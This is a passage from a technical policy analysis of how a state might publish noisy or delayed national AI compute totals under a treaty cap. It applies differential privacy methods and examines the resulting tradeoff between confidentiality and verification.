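Delay protects the timing of an expansion. If the state published every total two rounds late, D's new hall would appear in the public figures 180 days later. A competitor hoping to use the growth as advance notice of a new product might not see it until after the product's release.

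Satellite images often show the timing of a change already, so delay is more useful for hiding changes that can't be seen from outside, such as new chips in an existing building. But the late totals are still exact, so a rival can eventually subtract them and get D's 60.

Capacity also lasts longer than any practical delay. The example state's total doesn't change after round 3. If the state published its round 3 total five rounds late, in round 8, the figure would be 450 days old but still exact.

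The plutonium declarations show how late such figures can arrive when nobody needs them to enforce a limit. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the United States of America Concerning Its Policies* (2001) gave other governments the American figures for the end of 1999 in November 2001, almost 23 months later. Japan sent its figures for the end of 2001 after ten months and those for the end of 2002 after eight, according to the IAEA.

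Under a compute cap, a delay like this would be dangerous. Suppose that a state exceeds the cap just after a declaration date and stays above it. The longest time before the public can see this is

time between rounds + delay

With rounds every 90 days and no delay in publication, excess chips could go up to 90 days before showing in the public total. With a delay of a year, that rises to about 450 days, long enough to train a very large model on them. The total would still be useful as a historical record, but not as an early warning. A state could reasonably delay the public figure only if somebody else had already seen the current one in confidence.

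### Publishing less often

Longer intervals between declarations blend more changes into each difference and also let bands hide the total for longer. If each band is 100 wide and a reader knows how much the total changes between rounds, eight quarterly bands let the reader narrow the total to a range of 22 on average, while two yearly bands over the same two years narrow it only to 67.

A state might also publish an average for the year instead of the total on one date, but yearly averages can reveal when a hall opened as well as its size. Under the EU regulation, an operator reports a weighted average of a site's installed power if it changes during the year. Suppose that a hall of 60 opens on 1 October and nothing else changes. The average for that year rises by only 15, because the hall was open for a quarter of it. The next year's average rises by the remaining 45. A rival who knows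 that there was only one change can add the two rises to get 60, then divide 15 by 60 to find that the hall opened about three months before the end of the first year.

Averages are a poor way to check a cap because they can hide a breach. If the cap were 1,500, a state with 1,600 for three months and 1,440 for the other nine would report an average of 1,480, despite having exceeded the cap for a quarter of the year. A total for a fixed date can also miss a breach, since a state could exceed the cap between two dates and come back under it before the second.

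## Adding random noise to one total

With merging, rounding, bands and delay, everything a state publishes is still true. A state can also publish a total that is wrong by a random amount. In round 1, it might draw an error of −37 thousand and publish 1,363 thousand H100e instead of 1,400 thousand. The state can reveal how it draws the error, as long as it keeps the error itself secret.

Adding random noise lets a designer prove a limit on what the published total reveals, even to a rival who already knows the capacity of every facility but one. The disclosure tests don't provide such a guarantee. At p = 10, the round 1 total passed at first but failed once B's operator had a rough idea of the smaller sites' capacities.

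### What differential privacy promises

The usual form of this limit is differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three other computer scientists proposed in 2006. It compares neighbouring datasets. In the standard definition, two datasets are neighbours if one has a single record more than the other. Here the dataset is the list of facilities, and one of its neighbours is the same list without E. A random method M of producing the published figure is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible figures,

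P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

At ε = 0, every figure would be equally likely with or without E, so publishing the figure would reveal nothing about E. At ε = 1, no figure can be more than e (about 2.7) times as likely with E as without it, or the reverse.

The noise this takes depends on the sensitivity Δ, the most that the true total can change between two neighbours. The Laplace mechanism draws an error z with the density

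e^(−|z|/b) / 2b, where b = Δ/ε

Going from one list to its neighbour shifts the centre of this distribution by at most Δ, so the density at any point changes by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b), which equals e^ε. The standard deviation is √2 × b.

The Gaussian mechanism draws the noise from a bell curve instead. The tails of a bell curve fall so steeply that no fixed ε covers them, so the mechanism has a different form of guarantee, which Webb and colleagues use. It is stated in terms of μ = Δ/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Telling the two lists apart is at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or from one centred on μ, both with standard deviation 1.

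Both parameters limit the best test a rival could run. Suppose a rival wants to know whether E exists and accepts a 5% risk of saying yes when it doesn't. If E does exist, the rival's chance of detecting it is at most

e^ε × 5% under ε, or Φ(Φ⁻¹(5%) + μ) under μ

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. (The first formula holds for small risks like this one.) A rival who ignored the published figure and guessed would have a 5% chance.

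| Guarantee | Standard deviation of the noise | Best chance of detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ε = 0.5 | 2.8 × Δ | 8% |
| ε = 1 | 1.4 × Δ | 14% |
| ε = 2 | 0.7 × Δ | 37% |
| μ = 0.5 | 2.0 × Δ | 13% |
| μ = 1 | 1.0 × Δ | 26% |
| μ = 2 | 0.5 × Δ | 64% |

An ε of 1 therefore gives a stronger guarantee than a μ of 1. Holding the rival to 14% with Gaussian noise would require a standard deviation of 1.8 × Δ, more than Laplace noise needs. Webb and colleagues find the same for a single release, but Gaussian noise does better once there are several releases.

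### Hiding whether a facility exists

Under the standard definition, the noise has to hide the presence of any facility, including A. Removing A changes the total by 900. At ε = 1, the Laplace noise therefore has a scale of 900 and a standard deviation of about 1,273, compared with a total of 1,400. Half of all published figures would be wrong by more than 620, and about one in ten would be negative. This calculation understates the noise required, because the sensitivity has to cover the largest facility that could be on the list, not just the largest one that is.

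A common remedy is to limit how much each record can count. If the state counted no facility as more than 250, the noise's standard deviation would drop to 354, but the total before noise would be 750 instead of 1,400. In *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy*, Seeman, Sexton and colleagues (2023) tested such limits on a synthetic version of the US Census Bureau's County Business Patterns, which contains employment and payroll by county and industry. At each of the three limits, most of the employment and payroll totals were wrong by more than 5%.

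The noise also hides whether A exists, when only A's capacity needs to be secret. Webb and colleagues point out that businesses advertise their existence and occupy buildings that anyone can see, so a statistical office seldom needs to hide that they exist. The same is true of a data centre as large as A. A small site that no rival has found may need its existence hidden, but doing this for E alone needs a sensitivity of only 50.

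### Weaker guarantees for larger facilities

Seeman and colleagues still protect a record's presence, but let the strength of the guarantee depend on the record's size. Their per-record differential privacy uses a policy function that gives the maximum privacy loss for each possible record. The office publishes the function but keeps the loss of each actual record secret, because anyone who knew A's loss could work backwards to A's capacity.

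Unit splitting cuts large records into pieces below a threshold and scales the noise to one piece. The privacy loss, ρ, is Δ²/(2σ²) for Gaussian noise, or half the square of μ. A record cut into k pieces has k² times the loss of a record left whole. With a threshold of 50, E stays whole, D becomes two pieces, C three, B five and A 18. Noise with a standard deviation of 50 protects E at μ = 1. A's loss is 324 times E's, which corresponds to μ = 18, so a rival could be practically certain that A exists.

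For a single sum, splitting records changes only the amount of noise, since the pieces add up to the same total. The method's advantage is that it makes the privacy loss of large records explicit. It works well when large records are rare. In one test on simulated data, Seeman and colleagues got a median error of 10%, with fewer than 1% of records having a privacy loss above the basic level.

Privacy loss that grows with the square of the size still grows very fast. In *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy*, Finley, Caruso and colleagues (2025) give an example with a threshold of 10, where an establishment with 10,000 employees has a million times the loss of one with five. They propose two kinds of mechanism whose loss grows more slowly.

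The first kind transforms the total, for instance by taking its fourth root, then adds Gaussian noise and reverses the transformation. In the same example, the fourth root gives the large establishment a loss of 12.5 and the small one 0.3. With a logarithm, the losses are 10.6 and 0.4. However, the noise grows with the total. On simulated County Business Patterns data, about three quarters or more of the logarithmic method's errors exceeded 10% in every size group. Finley and colleagues think errors this large would probably rule out the method for County Business Patterns.

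The square-root version would also be a poor choice for a national compute total. With a standard deviation of 127 on the round 1 total, ordinary Gaussian noise gives A a loss of 25 and E a loss of 0.08. The square-root version gives them losses of 156 and 8.7. It does worse for both because its guarantee has to hold even if the facility were the only one in the total, and in that case the transformation adds very little noise.

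The second kind adds noise directly to the total but draws it from a distribution with thick tails, which makes large errors more common. If a large facility shifts this distribution, it still overlaps substantially with the unshifted one. Finley and colleagues found that this gave errors comparable to those of Gaussian noise, and much lower losses for the largest records. However, it can weaken the guarantee for smaller records. In a test on US cattle numbers, the most slowly growing functions gave most records a weaker guarantee and improved it very little for the largest.

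### Is it fair to protect the largest least?

Webb and colleagues object to this whole approach as policy, because an agency would have to tell some businesses that their protection is strictly weaker than everyone else's, even though the law often promises confidentiality to all. Seeman and colleagues acknowledge that federal law often protects large contributors too, but reply that a large record describes more people and so matters more to the statistics, and that society may expect less privacy for a big organisation than for a small one. Finley and colleagues add that large firms often have to publish their confidential figures anyway, so they have less to lose from another disclosure.

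These replies are reasonable for a retail chain but not for a secret data centre. A is the site whose capacity a foreign state most wants to know, and no stock exchange requires the state to publish it. A weak guarantee about A's existence costs the state little, since satellites can see A. A weak guarantee about A's capacity is another matter, and a policy function based on presence doesn't address capacity directly. (Finley and colleagues do analyse the protection of values separately, in an appendix.)

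### A range around each capacity

Webb and colleagues propose to change what counts as a neighbour. In their Gaussian establishment privacy, two datasets are neighbours if they list the same establishments and differ in the values of only one, and those values are close. Every establishment gets the same μ. What varies with size is how close two values have to be, which depends on a function ψ and a distance γ:

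|ψ(x) − ψ(y)| ≤ γ

If ψ is a logarithm, the protected range is a fixed percentage of the value. Webb and colleagues recommend the square root instead, which protects the range from (√x − γ)² to (√x + γ)². As x grows, this range gets wider in absolute terms but narrower as a percentage of x. The table uses γ = 0.1 for the logarithm and γ = 1.5 for the square root, so that A's range extends about 90 above and below its value in both cases.

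| Facility | Capacity | Range with logarithm | Range with square root |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 900 | 814 to 995 | 812 to 992 |
| B | 250 | 226 to 276 | 205 to 300 |
| C | 120 | 109 to 133 | 89 to 155 |
| D | 80 | 72 to 88 | 55 to 109 |
| E | 50 | 45 to 55 | 31 to 73 |

Their argument for the square root starts from what an attacker could find out without the statistics. A passer-by can count the staff of an ice-cream shop to within one or two people, which is a large percentage of the total. Disneyland publishes its employment to the nearest thousand, which is a small percentage. Noise fixed at 10% would place a shop with three employees between 2.7 and 3.3, which gives it no protection, and would obscure Disneyland's employment far more than its own published figure does.

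This probably doesn't carry over to data centres. The error in outside estimates of a site's capacity is about the same percentage at every size, roughly 26% in the earlier example, which fits the logarithm better. For a single national total, the choice of function hardly matters, because the noise has to cover the widest range on the list, which is A's and is about 90 with either function. The choice would matter if the state also published a breakdown.

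The method makes protection less unequal between large and small facilities but doesn't equalize it. The guarantee weakens by one μ for every step of γ between two values. With the square root, A's capacity is 20 steps from zero and E's is fewer than five, so the method still protects A's existence much less than E's.

Webb and colleagues tested the square-root version on confidential employment data for a US state they can't name. One of their mechanisms adds noise to the square root of each total. The other first makes a noisy estimate of each establishment's figure and uses it to set a ceiling that the establishment very probably doesn't exceed. It then scales the noise to the protected range of the largest ceiling in the group. The team combined the noisy answers into an artificial list of establishments and compared its totals with the real ones.

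The state's total employment came out 6,198 too low with the first mechanism and 118 too low with the second. With both, all but the smallest industry groups were within 3% of the true value. The median county was only 252 too low with the first mechanism and 11 too low with the second, but the mean county error was more than 4,000 with both. These means don't fit the state figures, because the county errors should add up to the state error.

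These results are encouraging for employment statistics, but the same mechanisms would do worse on a compute declaration. The second mechanism did well on the state total because no single employer dominates that total, whereas A has 64% of the example state's compute. The privacy guarantee was also fairly loose. Across all the releases, μ was 2.28, so a rival accepting a 5% risk of a false positive could have up to a 74% chance of telling a true value from one at the edge of its range. For an employer with 36,000 employees, that edge is only about 190 employees from the true value.

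### The older multiplicative noise

Protecting a fixed percentage is an older idea. In 1996 Timothy Evans, Laura Zayatz and John Slanta proposed multiplying each establishment's figures by a random number close to either 0.9 or 1.1 before adding them up. The US Census Bureau later used the method for some of its business tables. The errors largely cancel in a total with many establishments, but not in one that consists mostly of a single establishment, where the protection is needed.

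If A and C draw 1.1 and the other three draw 0.9, the round 1 total is 1,464. A's draw raises the total by 90, and the other four together lower it by only 26. Across all possible draws, the total has a standard deviation of about 95, nearly all of it from A.

The method protects capacities but does not hide existence, and Seeman and colleagues note that it has no formal guarantee. One weakness is that the multipliers have limits. Suppose they always lie between 0.88 and 0.92 or between 1.08 and 1.12, and the state publishes 990 for a province containing only A. A's capacity must then be between 884 and 917 or between 1,076 and 1,125. A rival with other evidence that rules out the higher range knows A's capacity to within 2%. Webb and colleagues cite an evaluation that found too little protection for small figures and significant distortion of large ones.

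### Noise for a protected range of 90

The simplest scheme for the example state gives every facility the same protected range of 90 on each side, which is 10% of A's capacity. Two lists are neighbours if they differ in the capacity of one facility by at most 90, so the sensitivity is 90 instead of 900. At ε = 1, the Laplace scale is 90 and the standard deviation is 127, a tenth of the standard deviation needed to hide A's existence. The published figure would be within 270 of the true total 95% of the time.

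The next table is for the best-informed rival possible, who knows everything about the other four facilities and accepts a 5% risk of error.

| What the rival wants to find out | Difference in the total | Privacy loss (ε) | Chance of detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether E exists | 50 | 0.56 | 9% |
| Whether A has 990 rather than 900 | 90 | 1 | 14% |
| Whether A has 1,080 rather than 900 | 180 | 2 | 37% |
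| Whether A exists | 900 | 10 | Over 99.9% |

The noise protects E well. This rival could calculate E's exact capacity from a total without noise, but the noisy total barely helps it tell whether E exists.

A's protection is weaker than the term "protected range" suggests. The rival can't reliably tell 900 from 990, but it can still estimate A's capacity by subtracting the other four capacities from the published figure. The error in this estimate equals the noise, so the estimate is within 90 of the truth 63% of the time (1 − 1/e). To reduce that to 30%, the state would need a Laplace scale of about 252, which gives a standard deviation of about 357. A state that wants to keep a rival from placing A within a range therefore has to choose ε based on the probability that the estimate falls within that range of the truth.

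A more realistic rival has only outside estimates with a 26% error. Its standard error on A is 234 before publication, 72 after an exact total is published, and about 125 after a total with this noise is published. The chance that its best estimate is within 90 of the truth is 30% without a published total, 79% with an exact one, and about 53% with a noisy one. Its errors on B and E hardly change. The noise prevents a good part, but not all, of the leak about A.

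Noise with thicker tails wouldn't help. One of the distributions that Finley and colleagues use, with the same standard deviation of 127, lowers the loss on A's existence from 10 to 8.8, which still gives no protection. It also raises the loss on a change of 90 from 1 to 2.8 and on E's existence from 0.56 to 2.1, so it protects capacities less in order to improve a guarantee the state doesn't need.

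The state can publish the scale of the noise to help readers judge the figure, but it must not calculate that scale from its secret data. If everyone knows that the protected range is 10% of the largest facility, a published scale of 90 at ε = 1 reveals that A has 900. The parties would do better to agree on a round number in advance. If a company with several sites wants to hide simultaneous changes at all of them, the range has to cover the sum of those changes. For example, two sites that each change by 90 need a sensitivity of 180.

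The state may also round the noisy figure, since further changes to it don't weaken the guarantee unless they use the true data again. But Finley and colleagues warn that ordinary software for generating random numbers only approximates the intended distribution, sometimes badly enough to destroy the guarantee. A state would therefore need specially written software. Other governments would want to inspect it, because a state that controls the random draw could choose an error that suits it.

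## Keeping noise effective over many rounds

Noise with a standard deviation of 127 thousand H100e hides much of what a single total would otherwise reveal about facility A. But the state must publish again 90 days later. If it draws a new error each time, a rival that sees no construction can treat the figures as repeated measurements of the same total and average them.

Suppose the state publishes 1,570, 1,305, 1,508, 1,440, 1,579 and 1,262 in rounds 3 to 8, while the true total stays at 1,480. The average is 1,444, which is closer to the truth than five of the six figures. In general, the average of n figures has a standard deviation of

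127/√n

The standard error of a rival's average is 52 after six rounds and 20 after 40 rounds, which is about ten years of quarterly declarations. With Laplace noise, a rival can do better in a long series by taking the median, whose standard error after n rounds approaches 90/√n.

A rival whose outside estimates have a 26% error can use one noisy total from these rounds to estimate A's capacity with an error of 128. With an exact total, the error would be 77. Averaging six noisy totals reduces the error to 90, which removes about three quarters of the protection the noise provided. The best-informed rival, who knows the other four capacities, has a 14% chance of detecting a difference of 90 in A's capacity after one round and about an 80% chance after eight.

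Averaging also reveals changes, but more slowly. The state published only one figure before D's new hall opened, so any estimate of the hall's size has an error of at least 127. If nothing else had changed for 20 rounds before the opening and 20 rounds after, comparing the two averages would estimate the hall's size, 60, with an error of 40.

### Using the same error again

The state could instead draw one error in round 1 and keep it. With an error of −37, it would publish 1,363, then 1,423, then 1,443 from round 3 on. Averaging these figures doesn't reduce the error, but subtracting each from the next gives the exact changes in the true total, 60 and 20. If a rival learns the true total for one round, it can correct all the others.

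The US Census Bureau faced this choice with its Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which cover local employment, hiring and earnings, and chose to reuse the noise. *Dynamically consistent noise infusion and partially synthetic data as confidentiality protection measures* (Abowd, Gittings and colleagues, 2012) describes the method, which extends the multiplicative noise of Evans, Zayatz and Slanta. The Bureau draws each establishment's multiplier once and applies it in every quarter and revision. It keeps the limits of the multipliers secret. All of a company's establishments get multipliers on the same side of 1, so the errors within one company can't cancel out.

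With the multipliers from the earlier example, 1.1 for A and C and 0.9 for the rest, the state would publish 1,464 in the first round, 1,518 in the second and 1,542 in every later round. D's addition of 60 raises the published total by 54. A rival who knows that only D changed, and that multipliers lie between 0.88 and 0.92 or between 1.08 and 1.12, can conclude that D added either 59 to 61 or 48 to 50.

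For changes in employment, the Bureau used a different formula:

published change = true change × (distorted level / true level)

Here the levels are averages over the period, so D's 60 would appear as about 63. Dividing the distorted change by this distorted level gives the true growth rate, 4.2%. Abowd and colleagues present this accuracy over time as a strength of the method, which it is for labour economists, but it also reveals expansions that a state wants to hide.

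A compromise is to draw a new error only when the total changes. This is called memoisation, and some software that collects usage data from people's devices uses it. Rounds 3 to 8 would then share one error, so averaging them would be useless, and the differences of 60 and 20 would each be blurred by two separate errors. However, the published figure would now change exactly when the total does, so a rival watching a new hall would know whether the state had declared any chips there. No value of ε can bound this leak, because an unchanged figure is certain if the total stays the same and practically impossible if it changes. A state might accept the leak if satellites show the timing anyway. But each change elsewhere also gives the rival a fresh measurement of A, so averaging works again after many changes.

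### The American ban on noise

The Census Bureau may have to stop adding noise to its Quarterly Workforce Indicators. A US Commerce Department order, effective 4 June 2026, states that noise "shall not be used for any statistical product" of the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis, according to the Data Foundation's *DAO 216-26 Fact Sheet* (2026). The two agencies must publish coarser figures instead, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. EIG's *a new threat to economic data*, by a former Census Bureau economist, lists the Indicators among the affected products. The Bureau completed another release of the Indicators in September (*Census Bureau Releases 2026 Q3 Quarterly Workforce Indicators Data* (2026)), but the announcement doesn't mention how it protected the data.

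The order doesn't apply to declarations under a treaty, but the reason behind it would come up there too. A Commerce spokesperson argued that indiscriminate use of noise had "cast doubt on" the integrity of the department's figures (MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026)). A government that distrusts deliberate errors in its own employment statistics is unlikely to trust them more in a rival's compute total.

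### Adding up the privacy loss

A designer who wants fresh noise in every round has to make it large enough to survive averaging. Composition rules give the combined privacy loss of several releases, and the limit that the designer sets on this sum is called the privacy budget. Under simple composition, the ε values add up. To keep the total at 1 over eight rounds, each round can have only 1/8, so the Laplace scale rises from 90 to 720. For Gaussian noise, Webb and colleagues use a rule that adds the losses in squares:

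total μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μₙ²)

The noise's standard deviation therefore only has to grow with the square root of the number of rounds. For eight rounds at a total μ of 1, it is 90 × √8, or about 255.

| Rounds | Standard deviation, Laplace (total ε = 1) | Standard deviation, Gaussian (total μ = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 127 | 90 |
| 8 | 1,018 | 255 |
| 40 | 5,091 | 569 |

The Laplace column gives the stronger guarantee. Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of about 466 to keep the same 14% chance of detection over eight rounds, which is still less than half the standard deviation of the Laplace noise. Simple composition is also pessimistic, because it assumes that every round's figure is as revealing as possible. The best test against eight rounds of Laplace noise at scale 720 would succeed only about 10% of the time.

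The budget has to cover everything the state calculates from the same register, including corrections and provincial breakdowns. The parties don't have to divide it in advance. Webb and colleagues note that the rule still holds if someone chooses the noise for a later release after seeing the earlier ones, as long as the squares stay within the limit.

### Hiding one change or a whole history

The 255 covers a difference of up to 90 in one facility's capacity in each of the eight rounds, in any pattern, so it protects the facility's whole history within that range. A weaker guarantee covers one change at a time, under which two histories are neighbours if they differ in a single change at one facility, such as whether D added 60 in round 2. A facility's starting capacity counts as a change in round 1.

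The one-change guarantee weakens when a rival asks about several changes together. For k changes, the limit is k × μ. *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Harrison and Leeman, 2026) gives the matching rule for ε. If D opened a hall of 60 in each of eight rounds, each hall would be protected at μ = 1, but the limit for the whole expansion of 480 would be μ = 8, which is practically no protection.

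A treaty designer probably needs only the one-change guarantee. Satellites would show that a site had gained eight halls, whatever the state published. The state can still hide how many chips went into a particular hall, or whether A has 900 or 990. Most facilities also change rarely, and in the example none changes more than once after round 1.

If each round gets fresh noise, the weaker guarantee doesn't reduce the amount of noise needed. A change in round 1 stays in all eight totals, so hiding a change of 60 takes noise of 60 × √8, or about 170, and hiding a change of 90 takes about 255, the same as before. Correlating the noise across rounds is what allows less of it.

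### The binary tree mechanism on eight rounds

The standard way to link them is the binary tree mechanism, which two teams proposed independently around 2010. It adds noise to the changes, grouped into blocks, instead of to the totals:

1. The state lists the changes. In the example they are 1,400 in round 1, 60 in round 2, 20 in round 3 and zero after that.
2. It adds them up in blocks of one, two, four and eight rounds. Block 1–2 holds 1,460, block 1–4 holds 1,480 and block 5–6 holds zero.
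3. It draws one error for each block and keeps it.
4. In each round, it publishes the sum of the fewest noisy blocks that cover all the rounds so far.

The total for round 7, for instance, is the sum of blocks 1–4, 5–6 and 7, so it contains three errors instead of seven. Each change belongs to at most four blocks. The change of 1,400 in round 1, for example, is in blocks 1, 1–2, 1–4 and 1–8. Altering one change by 60 shifts up to four noisy sums by 60 each, so every block needs noise with a standard deviation of 60 × √4, or 120, to keep μ = 1.

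| Round | Blocks used | Error with the tree | Error with fresh noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 120 | 170 |
| 2 | 1–2 | 120 | 170 |
| 3 | 1–2, 3 | 170 | 170 |
| 4 | 1–4 | 120 | 170 |
| 5 | 1–4, 5 | 170 | 170 |
| 6 | 1–4, 5–6 | 170 | 170 |
| 7 | 1–4, 5–6, 7 | 208 | 170 |
| 8 | 1–8 | 120 | 170 |

The tree has the lower error in four rounds and the same error in three, but in round 7 its error is 208, compared with 170 for fresh noise. At this length, fresh noise is therefore better for a designer who cares most about the worst round. As the number of rounds grows, the advantage switches back and forth between the two methods until, at 21 rounds or more (about five years of quarterly declarations), the tree always has the lower worst-round error.

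The tree is one member of a larger family, known as matrix factorisation mechanisms, and others in the family do better over short series. One of them makes each round's error a weighted sum of a new draw and all the earlier draws:

error in round t = zₜ + (1/2)zₜ₋₁ + (3/8)zₜ₋₂ + (5/16)zₜ₋₃ + …

Each weight is the previous weight multiplied by (2k − 1)/(2k), with k = 1 for the first multiplication. Hiding a change of 60 at μ = 1 over eight rounds requires each draw z to have a standard deviation of 79. The standard deviation of the error in the published total rises from 79 in round 1 to 103 in round 8.

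A rival who knows the weights can undo them and recover a series with separate noise of 79 in each round. But in that series, D's 60 appears as 60 in round 2, 30 in round 3, 22.5 in round 4 and so on. Over eight rounds, the square root of the sum of the squares of these amounts is no more than 79, the size of the noise in each round, so μ is at most 1.

| Worst-round error when hiding a change of 60 at μ = 1 | 8 rounds | 40 rounds |
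| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh noise | 170 | 379 |
| Binary tree | 208 | 329 |
| Weighted draws | 103 | 134 |

Hiding a change of 90 instead would raise all these figures by half. Declaring often also adds less error with the weighted draws than with fresh noise. Over ten years, going from yearly to quarterly rounds would raise the error from 107 to 134 with the weighted draws, but double it from 190 to 379 with fresh noise.

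### What the 2026 proofs settle

Researchers had long wondered whether some cleverer mechanism could escape the growth in error with the number of rounds n. With Laplace noise, the largest error the tree makes in any round grows in proportion to log² n, but the best known lower limit for any mechanism was only log n. Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen (2026), in *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting*, closed the gap. They proved that every ε-differentially private mechanism has an expected largest error of at least a constant times

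log² n / ε

Gaussian noise needs a looser definition of privacy, which adds a small allowance δ to the right-hand side of the ε inequality. For a small fixed δ, they proved a limit of log^(3/2) n, which also matches the tree. Harrison and Leeman, working at the same time, proved matching limits for every δ up to 1/4 and for the average squared error.

In both proofs, a rival searches for one altered change by comparing the published figures across branches of a tree of rounds. If the errors were too small, the rival would find the change more often than the privacy guarantee permits. These limits on how small the errors can be hold even for a mechanism that has the entire series in advance, so a state wouldn't avoid them by planning all its construction years ahead.

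Harrison and Leeman also mention a mechanism that shows why δ must be tiny: publishing one randomly chosen record in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ equal to one divided by the number of records. With five facilities, a state could publish the exact capacity of one, chosen at random, and still meet the definition at δ = 1/5.

These theorems describe how errors grow in very long series and leave the constants unspecified, so a designer can't use them to choose a scheme for 8 or 40 rounds. With Gaussian noise, the typical error of both the tree and the weighted draws grows in proportion to log n, so the two are equally good by the theorems' measure. Yet one has twice the error of the other at 8 rounds, and about two and a half times the error at 40.

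The limits also apply only once n times the larger of ε and δ exceeds another unspecified constant. Harrison and Leeman show that below that constant, publishing zero every time is as good as any other method, up to a constant factor. The example state is close to this situation. Suppose it published a noisy total in round 1, with a standard deviation of 60, and repeated that figure in every later round. From round 3 on, the figure would also be out of date by 80, so its typical error would be 100. The weighted draws have an error of 93 to 103 in those rounds. With changes this small, other governments learn little more about the total from eight noisy rounds than from one, although a repeated figure would never show a large breach and the weighted draws could.

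### When the budget runs out

Eight quarterly rounds last less than two years, but a treaty might run for decades. Under a cap, the state can't stop declaring once it has used up the budget. It could avoid running out by using half of what remains of μ² in each round. To protect a range of 90, the noise would then need a standard deviation of 1,440 by round 8, nearly as much as the total.

Some companies simply renew the privacy budget. In *Continual Counting with Gradual Privacy Expiration*, Andersson, Pagh and colleagues (2024) cite a finding that Apple did this in its first large deployment of differential privacy. They call the practice very problematic because the privacy loss can multiply with each renewal if new releases reuse old data. Compute declarations do reuse old data, since A's chips remain in the total for years. With Gaussian noise, five successive budgets of μ = 1 combine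 to give a μ of 2.2, which would raise the best-informed rival's chance of detection from 26% to 72%.

A third possibility is to let old data lose protection gradually, which is known as privacy expiration. The designer chooses a function g and guarantees that a change made d rounds ago has a privacy loss of at most

ε × g(d)

Fresh Laplace noise of constant size satisfies this with g(d) = d. Averaging defeated this scheme at the start, but here the designer openly accepts that its privacy loss grows. Andersson and colleagues also analyse a variant of the tree with g(d) = 2 log₂(d + 1) + 2. After 39 rounds, the variant limits the loss to about 13ε, compared with 39ε for fresh noise. After seven rounds, the length of the example, the variant has no advantage because its limit is 8ε, compared with 7ε for fresh noise.

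Their main algorithm lets the designer choose how fast protection fades. If the loss grows slightly faster than log^(3/2) d, the expected squared error in each round no longer has to grow with the number of rounds. The algorithm can also withhold all information about a change for the first few rounds, which has the same effect as publishing late.

Expiration works well for the size of an expansion, which matters less to a competitor once the new product is out, but badly for A's capacity, which is still current years later. The state could treat the two separately by drawing one permanent error for the round 1 total, with a standard deviation of 90, and adding separate noise to the changes after that. The starting capacities enter the published series only through that first noisy total, so they stay protected at μ = 1 indefinitely without renewal.

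The reused error then hides the level, and only the noise on the changes has to expire. With weighted draws that hide later changes of 60, the combined error in round 8 would be about 135. But a large site built after round 1 would appear as a series of changes, and as the protection on those changes faded, a rival could eventually work out the site's capacity.

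## Judging a noisy total against a cap

Under a cap, other governments also need the declaration to judge whether the state complies, and noise that misleads a rival misleads them as well. Suppose the noisy figure is all they have, and they treat anything above 1,500 thousand H100e as a violation. The noise is Laplace noise of scale 90, which hides a difference of 90 at one facility in a single round. The probability of a false alarm, in which a compliant state appears to exceed the cap, is then

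½ × e^(−headroom/90)

| Round | True total | Headroom | Chance of a false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,400 | 100 | 16% |
| 2 | 1,460 | 40 | 32% |
| 3 to 8 | 1,480 | 20 | 40% in each round |

The example state complies in all eight rounds, but with fresh noise in each round it has about a 97% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.84 × 0.68 × 0.60⁶) and should expect about three. The earlier averaging example was typical, with three of its six figures (1,570, 1,508 and 1,579) above the cap.

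Violations can also go unnoticed. If the state has 1,560, the published figure falls below the cap 26% of the time.

An alarm would also be weak evidence of cheating. Suppose one state in twenty is 100 over its cap of 1,500 and the others have 1,480. The violators would set off the alarm 84% of the time and the compliant states 40% of the time. But there are nineteen times as many compliant states, so only about one alarm in ten would come from a violator.

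### Staying below the cap or raising the alarm

To hold false alarms to a chosen rate, the true total has to be below the alarm line by at least

scale × ln(1/(2 × rate))

For a scale of 90 and a rate of 1% per round, this distance is 90 × ln 50, or about 352. Either the state or the other parties can provide it.

If the alarm stays at 1,500, the state has to keep its total at or below 1,148 to guard against false alarms. It would give up 252 in round 1, slightly more than all of facility B, and 332 from round 3 on. The unused 352 would cost about $11 billion at 2025 H100 prices. Only a cautious state would do this, because a state could instead accept the false alarms and legally use its full 1,500.

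If the parties raise the alarm to 1,852 instead, a state can use its whole cap with a 1% risk of a false alarm, but the alarm misses most overruns:

| Overrun | Chance of catching it in one round | Chance of catching it at least once in eight rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 2% | 15% |
| 100 | 3% | 22% |
| 200 | 9% | 54% |
| 352 | 50% | Over 99% |
| 500 | 90% | Over 99% |

A state at its cap could build a second facility of size 500, as large as B and A's three smallest neighbours combined, before the alarm became 90% reliable in a single round. The results for eight quarterly rounds, in the last column, look better, but those rounds take almost two years, and a state could train many models in that time.

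A false-alarm rate of 1% per round is not especially strict either. If ten states declared quarterly for ten years and all stayed exactly at their caps, there would be about four false alarms in total. To hold one state's risk of a false alarm to 1% over the ten years, the distance would have to be 684.

Moving the alarm line reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. For both error rates to be 1%, the totals that the parties want to tell apart must differ by 704, nearly half the cap.

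A better test wouldn't solve this, because the privacy guarantee applies to inspectors as much as to rivals. At ε = 1, a test that wrongly accuses a state at its cap 1% of the time can catch an extra 90 at one facility at most 2.7% of the time. For an extra 180 the limit is 7.4%, and for 270 it is 20%. With the guarantee that Webb and colleagues use, μ = 1, a test with the same false accusation rate could catch an extra 90 up to 9% of the time.

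Pujol, McKenna and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decision Making Using Privacy-Protected Data*, state the general limit. With probability 1 − δ, no ε-private method can distinguish two counts that differ by

(1/ε) × ln(1/δ)

For compute, the unit is one protected range. With ε = 1 and δ = 1%, the formula gives 4.6 ranges, or about 414. This is less than the 704 required with Laplace noise, so a better method might narrow the gap, but not by enough to enforce a cap with a headroom of 20.

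### The larger noise that eight rounds need

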